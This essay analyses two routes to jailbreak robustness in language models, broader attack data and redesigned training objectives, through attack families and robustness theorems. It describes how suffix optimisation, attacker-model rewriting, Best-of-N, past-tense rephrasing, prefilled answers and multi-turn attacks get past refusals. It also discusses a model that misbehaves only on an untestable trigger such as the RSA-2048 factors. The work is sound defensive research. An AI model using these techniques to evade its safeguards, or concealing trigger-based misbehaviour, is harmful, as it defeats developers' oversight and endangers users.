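# Data coverage versus objective design as routes to adversarial robustness in language models

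## What are the two routes to a robust language model?

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns probabilities to the responses that might follow it. It builds a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, so the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

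Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers also train the models they release to decline some requests, such as those for malware or help with weapons. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps declining when people deliberately try to get around that training.

Researchers have tried to make language models more robust to adversarial attacks in two ways. The first, data coverage, widens the set of prompts and attacks the model trains on. The second, objective design, changes the training loss (the number that training tries to make small), its target, or the place in the network where it acts. Researchers disagree about which works better against kinds of attack that were not used in training, which a released model will eventually face.

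### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

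Jailbreaks are possible because the model usually still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses abilities and seldom removes them, and a comparison of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around stable capabilities. If this is right, a prompt that fails to trigger a refusal will get an answer. Developers can then train the model to refuse a wider range of harmful prompts, or they can try to change the underlying capabilities.

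Prompt injection, which people often confuse with jailbreaking, involves planting instructions in a web page, document or piece of code that a model reads while working for somebody else. The OECD's summary of a taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately from misuse violations. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as different research problems. A jailbroken model produces content it should never produce for anyone, so refusal is always the right training target. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, which is wrong only because of who asked. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection were declining, but because the problems differ,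 this is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. Six of them recur in experiments on the two routes:

- Optimized suffixes. A search program adds a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, to the end of a harmful request, and adjusts it until a harmful answer becomes likely. The standard example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which needs access to the model's weights.
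- Attacker-model rewriting. A second language model rewrites the request, often over several rounds. PAIR and TAP are the usual test cases.
- Repeated random variation. The attacker submits many randomly altered copies of one request and needs only one to get through. The common name is Best-of-N.
- Rephrasing and translation. The meaning stays the same while the tense or the language changes. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that a model may refuse a complex optimized string and still answer the same request in the past tense.
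- Prefilled answers. The change is in the reply. The attacker supplies its opening words and the model continues from there. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, explain that a model has difficulty reversing course once a harmful answer has begun, since each token depends on those before it.
- Multi-turn attacks. The harmful request is spread over a conversation that approaches it gradually.

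Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, formulate suffix attacks and rewriting attacks as the same optimization problem, in which the attacker searches for the input that makes a chosen harmful response most probable. In a suffix attack, the attacker may alter only a few appended tokens, while in a rewriting attack they may alter the whole wording.

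Researchers have no agreed way to divide attacks into families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists seven, sorted by how the prompt gets past the safeguards, including persuasion and encoding. *SoK* (2026) also lists seven, but one of them covers every attack that relies mainly on another language model to write the prompts. A persuasive message written by an attacker model would count as persuasion under the first scheme and as a model-based attack under the second. If a defense were trained on human-written persuasion and tested on model-written persuasion, the test would therefore cover a new family only under the second scheme.

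A strict definition avoids most of this trouble. A family is unseen only if the defense was trained and tuned without any example from it or any output of the same generator. The definition includes tuning because it is easy to overlook. For example, Zou and colleagues say circuit breakers need no training on specific attacks, but they chose the method's settings using ready-made attack cases from the validation set of Mazeika and colleagues. Any family among those cases is not strictly unseen, even though the model never trained on it.

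### Counting successes and counting costs

The basic measure is the attack success rate. For a harmful behavior $b$ and $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ aimed at it, Mazeika and colleagues define it in essence as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, b\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not. Their judge counts a clear attempt as a success even when the resulting code has bugs, which keeps a model's willingness apart from its competence.

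Attack success rates depend so heavily on the judge $c$ that rates from two papers with different judges are close to incomparable. The judge is usually another language model, and judges vary widely in how often they agree with people. On a set of replies that humans had labeled, Mazeika and colleagues found that an older test designed mainly to detect refusals agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time, a judge built on GPT-4 about 88%, and their own fine-tuned judge about 93%. Sheshadri and colleagues checked a different automatic judge by hand and estimated that for some attacks most of the "successes" might be false positives. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which ran five attack families against seven models, found that even the ranking of the models changed with how success was measured.

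Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten tries, which is not comparable to a single-try rate. A related measure is the best-of-all rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in a suite succeeds. Suppose each of five attacks succeeds on 10% of requests. The best-of-all rate is 10% if they all succeed on the same requests, but 50% if they succeed on entirely different ones. The average over attacks is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the advantage a real attacker gains by trying all five.

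The opposite failure is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense can be trivially safe by refusing everything. Researchers check for this with sets of harmless prompts such as XSTest, and they check general ability with exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, noticed that earlier evaluations had tested safety with the model's chat formatting on and usefulness with it off, which no real user does. They wrote 40 harmless queries in the same grammatical style as a benchmark's harmful ones and asked them with the formatting on, so a model that had only learned to refuse that style would fail.

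### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training on inputs or internal states chosen to make the current model fail. Its standard form comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

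In the formula, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right output for it. The perturbation $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss $L$ is large when the model's output for the changed input $x+\delta$ is far from $y$. The max selects the permitted change that makes the loss largest. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over examples drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and the min selects the weights $\theta$ that make the average as small as possible.

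The inner problem is to find the worst $\delta$, and the outer problem is to update the weights against it. Training alternates between the two. For images, the inner search is usually projected gradient descent, which changes the input step by step in the direction that raises the loss and projects the change back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it falls outside. If the loss on an input is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model on that input, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

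For images, a natural choice of $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Text has no good equivalent. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, observe that measures such as edit distance fail to capture meaning. An image attack is also interesting only if a person would still recognize the original object, whereas Rando and colleagues argue that a jailbreak need not resemble any original prompt, because a model should not produce harmful output whatever the prompt. The defender therefore has to choose $\mathcal{S}$, and a real attacker need not stay within it.

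Xhonneux and colleagues compare two choices of $\mathcal{S}$, the set of possible attacks. In the first, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every sequence of $m$ tokens that an attacker could append to the prompt. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20 tokens give about $10^{90}$ candidates, and searching them is slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-center chip to build one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. In the second choice, the attacker may shift each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, by at most a distance $\epsilon$. The shifted vectors generally don't correspond to actual words, but the space is continuous, so gradients can guide the search directly and it takes little compute.

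Language models also call for a different loss. Someone attacking an image classifier is often content with any wrong label, whereas a jailbreaker wants a particular harmful response $\hat{y}$. The inner problem becomes a search for the $\delta$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most probable, and the outer problem, in the version Xhonneux and colleagues build on, becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\Big]$$

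The toward term raises the probability of the safe answer $y$, and the away term lowers the probability of the harmful one. The utility term is computed on $\mathcal{D}_u$, a retain set of ordinary conversations that keeps the model useful. Without this term, models tended to refuse every prompt.

### Three choices behind every method

Robust risk is the expected loss under the worst permitted perturbation. Hu and colleagues distinguish the empirical robust risk, taken over the training set, from the population robust risk, taken over all the inputs the model might receive. A defense can fall short because its training set represents those inputs badly, or because its inner search misses the worst perturbations near each example. Data coverage is meant to reduce the first error. The case against it depends on whether any finite training set can make that error small enough.

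A developer has to choose which prompts to train on ($\mathcal{D}$), which perturbations to allow ($\mathcal{S}$) and what to penalize ($L$). The main methods differ in these choices as follows.

| Method | Prompts or texts trained on | Perturbations allowed | What the loss penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Harmful requests as people would plainly write them | None | A low probability of refusing; in some versions also a high probability of the harmful answer |
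| Training on attack prompts | Harmful requests in the form one or more attacks give them | Whatever changes to the text those attacks make | The same |
| Continuous adversarial training | Plain harmful requests | Bounded shifts of the token embeddings | The same, measured under the shift |
| Latent adversarial training | Plain harmful requests | Bounded shifts of the activations in hidden layers | The same, measured under the shift |
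| Circuit breakers | Harmful answers, often with the request removed | None | Internal states that still point in their original, harmful direction |

A developer can collect successful attack prompts once and fine-tune on them, or keep regenerating the attacks as the model changes during training. Mazeika and colleagues took the second approach with R2D2, which maintains a pool of GCG attacks and updates some of them at every training step. Only the second approach has a real inner problem, which is to search for the attacks that work best against the current model. Xhonneux and colleagues class training on fixed attack collections as data augmentation because it never adapts to the current model's worst case.

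Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations between the lower part of the network, which computes them from the prompt, and the upper part, which turns them into a response. Sheshadri and colleagues expected this to cover more failures than perturbing the input, because models represent more abstract features in their hidden layers. In their jailbreak experiments, they perturbed four layers, only at the prompt's token positions.

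Circuit breakers drop the inner problem. Zou and colleagues run harmful text through the model in training and a frozen copy of the original, then compare their internal state vectors. The loss is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, so it disappears once the new state is at right angles to the old one. A second term penalizes changes to the states for retain-set text. The reasoning is that many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the internal states that produce it do not depend on which prompt the attacker used.

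Rando and colleagues also list external filters and random preprocessing of the input as defenses. These don't change the model's weights, so they fall outside a comparison of training methods.

### A difference of emphasis

The routes are less separate than they look in the table. Circuit breakers are the clearest case of objective design, yet Zou and colleagues describe the method as having two components, datasets and loss functions. They found that protection against a category of harm depended largely on how close the training data was to that category. They also added XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, to the retain set. Any reduction in over-refusal from that addition came from data coverage, even though the method is known for its loss function.

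Data also depends on the objective, since attack prompts affect a model's weights only through a training loss. R2D2 is usually cited as training on attacks, but its loss also includes an "away" term, which pushes the model away from harmful outputs and which plain refusal training may lack. Some methods deliberately combine the two routes. *MixAT* (2025) trains on discrete and continuous attacks together. Hu and colleagues generate many new prompts for each harmful answer and then apply continuous adversarial training to them, arguing that each step addresses an error the other does not.

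So it is more useful to ask which change adds more robustness when the rest stays fixed than to ask whether a method "uses data" or "uses an objective." This comparison is possible because the choices can vary separately. Sheshadri and colleagues, for instance, applied refusal training with no perturbations, with embedding perturbations, and with both embedding and hidden-layer perturbations.

The better route is the one that gives a model the lower attack success rate on unseen attack families, at equal over-refusal and equal capability. Over-refusal has to be equal because almost any method can lower the attack success rate by strengthening its safety terms and letting the model refuse more. A defense that fails less often but also refuses more nurses asking about overdoses may just have traded more over-refusal for fewer successful attacks, without getting better at telling harmful requests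 from harmless ones.

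## Does the argument that no finite set of attack examples suffices hold?

Critics of data coverage often argue that no set of attack examples could ever be large enough. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Attackers can submit far more inputs than any developer can train on.
2. Training on an attack example protects the model only against that example and inputs very close to it.
3. An attacker needs only one unprotected input that works, and can search for it.
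4. Therefore, no finite set of attack examples can make a model robust.

The argument's weakest step is from the claim that an input is unprotected to the claim that it works as an attack. The first two premises imply only that training guarantees nothing about most inputs. A model may still refuse a harmful prompt without such a guarantee, because it can generalize from the examples it was trained on. The third premise assumes that some unprotected input works and that attackers can find it. Researchers have tried to support that assumption in several ways, and some of their results are much stronger than others.

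### Too many inputs to cover

The simplest support is a count. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token suffixes is

$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

A developer who trained on a trillion different suffixes would have covered one in $10^{88}$.

The argument that no finite set of attack examples suffices makes sense only if "finite" means "feasible." Taken literally, its conclusion is false. The count it relies on, $10^{100}$, is finite, and so is the set of all possible prompts, because every model has a maximum prompt length. Training on every one of those prompts with the right response would be enough.

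The number of possible attacks also doesn't show that training on a finite set of examples must fail. There are just as many 20-token strings that an ordinary user might type, and models regularly give good answers to questions that appear nowhere in their training data.

Rare failures still matter because an attacker searches for them. Suppose a model failed on only one in $10^{30}$ of $10^{100}$ possible suffixes. No ordinary user would hit a failure by accident, but $10^{70}$ suffixes would still work, and a gradient-guided search such as GCG can find one without trying the rest. The number of working suffixes therefore matters for worst-case behavior, but we can't infer from it how common failures are or how easily a search finds them.

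### How many more examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) answers a version of this question for a problem simple enough to analyze fully. There are two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$. Each coordinate therefore has a signal of about 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about $d^{1/4}$, so a single coordinate is weak evidence of the class, but all $d$ together are enough to identify it.

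In this setting, one labeled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets $w = yx$ and classifies a new point $x'$ by the sign of $w \cdot x'$. With high probability, this rule is wrong at most 1% of the time.

Now let an attacker shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. The best attack pushes each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which changes the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A rough calculation shows what this does:

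- Without an attack, the score has a typical size of about $d$.
- If the learner averages $n$ examples, the noise left in each weight is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the attack shifts the score by about $\varepsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
- The classifier survives if this shift is smaller than $d$, which requires $n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this number of examples is enough, up to a constant, and that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half, about the same as always giving the same answer. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robustness therefore takes about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary accuracy, or about 100 times as many with 10,000 coordinates.

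A hundredfold increase is large but finite. The lower bound also holds for every learning algorithm, so a better loss function can't avoid it in this setting.

In a second setting, where every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$, robustness does not have to require extra data. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values removes small perturbations and needs no more data than for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white. Adding a rounding step gave nearly the best robustness then known against moderately strong attacks. Robustness was much harder to achieve on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. Adversarial training fit the training images even under attack, but accuracy on attacked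 test images was only 47%, compared with about 87% on unaltered ones.

The amount of data needed for robustness thus depends on the structure of the data and on how the model uses it. Hu and colleagues cite the result, along with the diversity of natural language, as a reason adversarial training falls short for language models. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorem is about a pair of normal distributions, so it doesn't give the amount of data needed for text.

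### Covering a space with balls

The premise that training protects only nearby inputs has a precise geometric form. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that realistic data lie on a surface $\mathcal{M}$ of low dimension $k$ inside a space of much higher dimension $d$. An attacker may step off the surface by up to $\varepsilon$, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube $\mathcal{M}^\varepsilon$ around it. Adversarial training on a set $X$ of examples guarantees correctness only in $X^\varepsilon$, the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around those examples. The share of the tube that the balls cover is at most

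$$\frac{|X|\;\omega_d\,\varepsilon^d}{\omega_{d-k}\,\varepsilon^{d-k}\,V} = \frac{\omega_d}{\omega_{d-k}} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon^k\,|X|}{V}$$

where $\omega_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions and $V$ is the $k$-dimensional size of the surface (its area, if $k$ is 2). On the left, the numerator is the total volume of the balls if none overlap, and the denominator is a lower bound on the volume of the tube. For a fixed number of examples, the bound falls to zero as $d - k$ grows.

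For a flat two-dimensional surface of area $A$, the right-hand side simplifies to $2\pi\varepsilon^2|X|/(dA)$. Suppose 100 examples are placed in an even grid on a square with sides of length 10, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The balls cover the whole square. But in a space of 1,000 dimensions, they cover at most 0.63% of the tube around the square, because so many directions lead away from it. Covering the tube would take at least 16,000 balls. For surfaces of higher dimension, the number needed grows at least as fast as $(d-k)^{k/2}$.

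These figures describe where training gives a guarantee. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect easy attacks outside the balls *if* the model behaves arbitrarily there, and another theorem in their paper shows how much depends on that condition. For two parallel flat surfaces, one for each class, they compare a learner that is sure to be right only inside balls around its examples with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives every point the label of the closest example. To get the whole tube right, the ball-based learner needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples as the nearest-neighbor classifier, a factor of 1,024 for $k = 20$.

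Although language models are not nearest-neighbor classifiers, the comparison shows that "training protects only nearby inputs" is an assumption about how a learner generalizes, and that it is false for at least one simple learner. Where the assumption holds, it is a problem for objective design too. Continuous adversarial training, the language model defense most similar to the ball-based learner, perturbs the embeddings of a finite set of prompts and counts as a change of objective.

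### Errors that more data would not remove

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, ask whether any classifier could be robust, whatever its training. Their simplest theorem puts the data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. Suppose a classifier assigns class $c$ to at most half of the sphere, and draw a random point that truly belongs to $c$. With probability at least

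$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

the classifier either gets this point wrong or would get it wrong after a step of length at most $\varepsilon$. $V_c$ is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. The proof uses the fact that in high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it. For example, let $n$ be 1,001, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1, and spread the class evenly over half of the sphere, so that $V_c = 2$. The probability is then at least 99.2%.

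This is a stronger claim than the finite-set argument, since neither infinite data nor a different loss would help. If the theorem carried over to language models, it would count equally against data coverage and objective design.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to language models. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how perturbations are measured. If a class is very concentrated, $V_c$ is huge and the bound is vacuous. They also found that dimension alone doesn't determine how easily a classifier is fooled. MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images (3,136 against 3,072), but CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool. They attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs, and add that nobody can know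 the exact properties of real image distributions. The result fits prompts even less well, because prompts don't lie on a sphere and a jailbreak need not be a small change to an existing prompt.

Even if the theorem did apply, the unavoidable errors might not be jailbreaks. A language model can be treated as a classifier with two classes, "refuse" and "answer." The theorem covers a class that takes up at most half of the space. If the model refuses on more than half of it, which it could do by refusing most gibberish, the theorem implies that prompts it should answer lie a short step from a refusal, but not that harmful prompts lie a short step from an answer. The guaranteed errors would then be over-refusals. Shafahi and colleagues similarly note that an image classifier allowed to reply "I don't know" can escape the theorems, although attackers can still make it less useful by pushing images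 into the "don't know" region.

### Inputs that nobody can write down

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, worried mainly about a model that behaves well throughout training and then very badly in some situation after release. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) builds on a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and seeks a worst-case guarantee that the model will never behave unacceptably on any input. The guarantee would still allow ordinary mistakes.

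Clean test results provide weak support for such a guarantee. Suppose inputs in testing and in use come independently from the same source, and a model has behaved acceptably $n$ times out of $n$. If every value of the model's true reliability $p$ was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next $m$ uses is

$$1 - \int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)\,p^n\,dp = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

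After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. Even these estimates are too optimistic when there is an attacker, because the inputs no longer come from the same source as the tests.

Some failures would escape any amount of testing. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes whose factors nobody has published. A model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained those factors would pass every test, because its developers couldn't write the prompt. Someone might still publish the factors one day. Testing can therefore miss a failure that a single example would reveal, if nobody can produce that example.

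Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's task. In place of a concrete input, the adversary supplies a description of one, which he calls a pseudo-input, such as "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048." He sets two conditions. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if there is a pseudo-input on which it would not, the adversary must be able to find it easily. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone," since no model could pass them. Hubinger replaces this hard limit with a weighting. For a description $\alpha$, the penalty is

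$$P(\text{a real input fits } \alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behavior} \mid \text{the input fits } \alpha)$$

so far-fetched descriptions count for little.

One description can cover an unlimited number of inputs, so a finite list of descriptions could in principle cover every input. The first premise, that there are too many inputs, is therefore no longer an obstacle. The remaining difficulty is estimating the second factor in the penalty, which requires predicting how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger assigns this task to an amplified version of the model, which is more capable and has human help and tools for inspecting the model's internals. He concedes that this overseer might share the faults it is supposed to find. Latent adversarial training later used a simpler form of the idea, perturbing hidden activations instead of using written descriptions.

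### A theorem about wrappers

A more recent impossibility theorem looks at first like a proof of the finite-set argument. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider wrappers, which are functions $D$ that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let $f(x)$ be a score for how badly the model misbehaves on prompt $x$, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold $\tau$. A wrapper might have three desirable properties:

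- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

Bhatt and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no wrapper has all three properties if $f$ is continuous, safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and the space of prompts is connected (roughly, in one piece) and Hausdorff (a mild technical condition).

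For example, let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. As $x$ approaches 0.5 from below, $D(x)$ also approaches 0.5, so continuity forces $D(0.5) = 0.5$. That output scores 0.5, which is not below the threshold. A discontinuous wrapper can avoid this by sending every number from 0.5 upward to 0.

The theorem guarantees a failure only at the boundary, where the score exactly equals $\tau$ and the behavior may be harmless. To show that clearly unsafe prompts survive, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the score rises across the boundary faster than the wrapper can lower it. They tested this on a grid of 82 kinds of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. A smooth wrapper left 68 of them unsafe, including all 3 that the theorem predicted. But this wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles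 to the direction in which the score falls, so it did little to make them safe. On the same grid, a wrapper that could jump up to eight cells left none unsafe.

Continuity is therefore doing most of the work, and it fits text badly. Prompts are sequences of separate tokens with nothing in between, so the space of prompts is not connected. A filter that blocks everything above a cutoff isn't continuous in the relevant sense either. Bhatt and colleagues offer two answers:

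- They show that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of observed scores, and that the theorem then holds for this surface. But the boundary point on it may not correspond to any prompt that a person could type.
- They prove a version for finite sets. If a wrapper preserves utility and is complete, it must send at least two different prompts to the same output. This is true, but it is no obstacle. A filter that replaces every harmful prompt with one harmless sentence does exactly that, and Bhatt and colleagues agree that this is how such a defense works.

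For trained models, continuity is a more natural assumption, because a network's outputs vary continuously with its token embeddings. But the theorem still doesn't apply to training, which changes $f$, whereas a wrapper changes only $x$. If training brings the score below $\tau$ everywhere, no unsafe prompts remain for the theorem to apply to. Bhatt and colleagues saw such a case in earlier measurements of GPT-5 mini, whose score never rose above their threshold of 0.5. They state that their results do not cover training or changes to the model's architecture, so the results count against neither data coverage nor objective design.

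### When a finite set is enough

A theorem about image classifiers counts against the argument. In *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, Zhao and Kronqvist (2024) want a network to classify correctly every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each training image it already gets right, which amounts to infinitely many requirements. They prove that correcting some finite set of adversarial examples satisfies them all, provided that some network can get those examples right without doing worse on the original training data.

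Suppose the network's outputs change at a rate of at most $L$ as the input changes, and the network gets a corrected example right by a margin $\delta$. Then it must also be right on every input in a ball of radius about $\delta/L$ around that example, and finitely many such balls cover the neighborhood of each training image.

A finite set of examples can still be too large to compute with, as Zhao and Kronqvist acknowledge. They suggest a margin such as $10^{-5}$. If $L$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, each ball spans one ten-thousandth of the neighborhood's width along each pixel. Filling the neighborhood of a single image then takes $(10^4)^{784} = 10^{3136}$ examples, far more than the number of suffixes. The theorem also guarantees robustness only around training images, not around new ones.

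In the experiments, however, even one adversarial example per class measurably improved robustness, so each example evidently affected the network far beyond its guaranteed ball. The best general reply to the finite-set argument is that an example's actual reach can be much larger than its tiny guaranteed reach, and only experiments can show how large it is for a given model and attack.

For the same reason, the argument can't favor objective design. Circuit breakers train on a finite collection of harmful texts, and continuous adversarial training starts from a finite list of prompts. If finite data ruled out robustness, both methods would fail too. A new objective might make each example protect against more attacks. Circuit breakers are meant to do this by acting on internal states that many different prompts share. The claim that they succeed is about generalization, and it needs the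 same evidence as the claim that training on many attacks carries over to new ones.

### Two errors with different remedies

When a defense does fail on a new attack, the two errors that Hu and colleagues distinguish, poor coverage and poor search, can be written as a sum. Write $\mathcal{R}_{pop}$ for the population robust risk and $\mathcal{R}_{emp}$ for the empirical one, and let $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{emp}$ be the risk that training actually measures with its imperfect search. Then

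$$\mathcal{R}_{pop} - \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{emp} = \underbrace{(\mathcal{R}_{pop} - \mathcal{R}_{emp})}_{\text{poor coverage}} + \underbrace{(\mathcal{R}_{emp} - \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{emp})}_{\text{poor search}}$$

The search error is never negative, since a search can miss the worst perturbation but can't find anything worse than it.

Hu and colleagues connect each error with a type of prompt. Data-specific prompts are natural text that tends to precede a harmful response, such as a request in the past tense. They usually work on many models, because models learn from much the same text. Model-specific prompts are improbable as natural text and exploit the quirks of one model, as GCG suffixes do. A stronger inner search helps against model-specific prompts but won't find past-tense requests if no training prompt is close to them. Training on more varied prompts helps against data-specific attacks,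 but the model remains vulnerable to optimized strings.

To reduce the coverage error, Hu and colleagues replace the fixed set of prompts with a generator, or surrogate. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage and can therefore write prompts to go with a given harmful response $y$. Let $\mathcal{R}_{diff}$ be the robust risk when prompts come from this generator. Their theorem makes two assumptions. The robust loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value. And the generator's prompts are distributed much like real ones:

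$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot \mid y),\, p^{\text{diff}}(\cdot \mid y)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true distribution of prompts for a response, $p^{\text{diff}}$ is the generator's, and TV is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. ($\varepsilon$ now measures the quality of the generator, not the size of a perturbation.) It follows that

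$$|\mathcal{R}_{pop} - \mathcal{R}_{diff}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

For a single response, swapping one distribution for the other changes the expected loss by at most $2M$ times the distance between them. Averaging over responses proves the bound.

For example, let the loss be 1 if some permitted perturbation of a prompt produces the harmful answer and 0 if none does, so that $M = 1$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the model's risk on generated prompts is 8%. The bound is $2 \times 1 \times 0.05 = 0.10$, so the true risk is at most 18%. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound would be 1, which gives no information.

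A generator with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 can still miss an entire class of attacks. Suppose that 5% of the real prompts for each response are in the past tense, and that the generator never writes one but is otherwise perfect. The distance is then exactly 0.05. A model that failed on every past-tense prompt and no others would have a true risk of only 5%, but an attacker who always used the past tense would succeed every time. The theorem bounds the average risk over natural prompts, whereas attackers can choose which prompts to use. The robust loss accounts for an attacker's choice among the permitted perturbations, but not for their choice of prompt from the distribution.

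There are other gaps between the theorem and a real training run. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because nobody knows the true distribution. The bound also concerns the generator's entire distribution, while Hu and colleagues trained on 1,600 prompts drawn from it, chosen for how well they worked as attacks and written for a fixed list of harmful behaviors. A better source doesn't remove the limits of a finite sample. The theorem supports the modest claim that a more faithful generator is a better source of samples.

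### What the argument establishes

The finite-set argument shows that attack examples alone can't certify a model's robustness. Each guarantee above also needs an assumption about what happens between the examples: a limit on how fast outputs change, a rule for extending labels, or a generator that resembles real prompts. For language models and open-ended jailbreaks, nobody has verified an assumption strong enough to give a useful guarantee.

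A low attack success rate on the attack families used in training shows that the model learned its training data. It is weak evidence of robustness to any other family, however many examples the training set contained, because the number of examples doesn't determine how well the training generalizes.

The argument doesn't establish that a model trained on attacks will fail against new ones, or that a different objective would do better. Developers who claim robustness from either broader data or a new loss need to measure it on attack families that the defense never used.

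## How far does training on attack examples carry?

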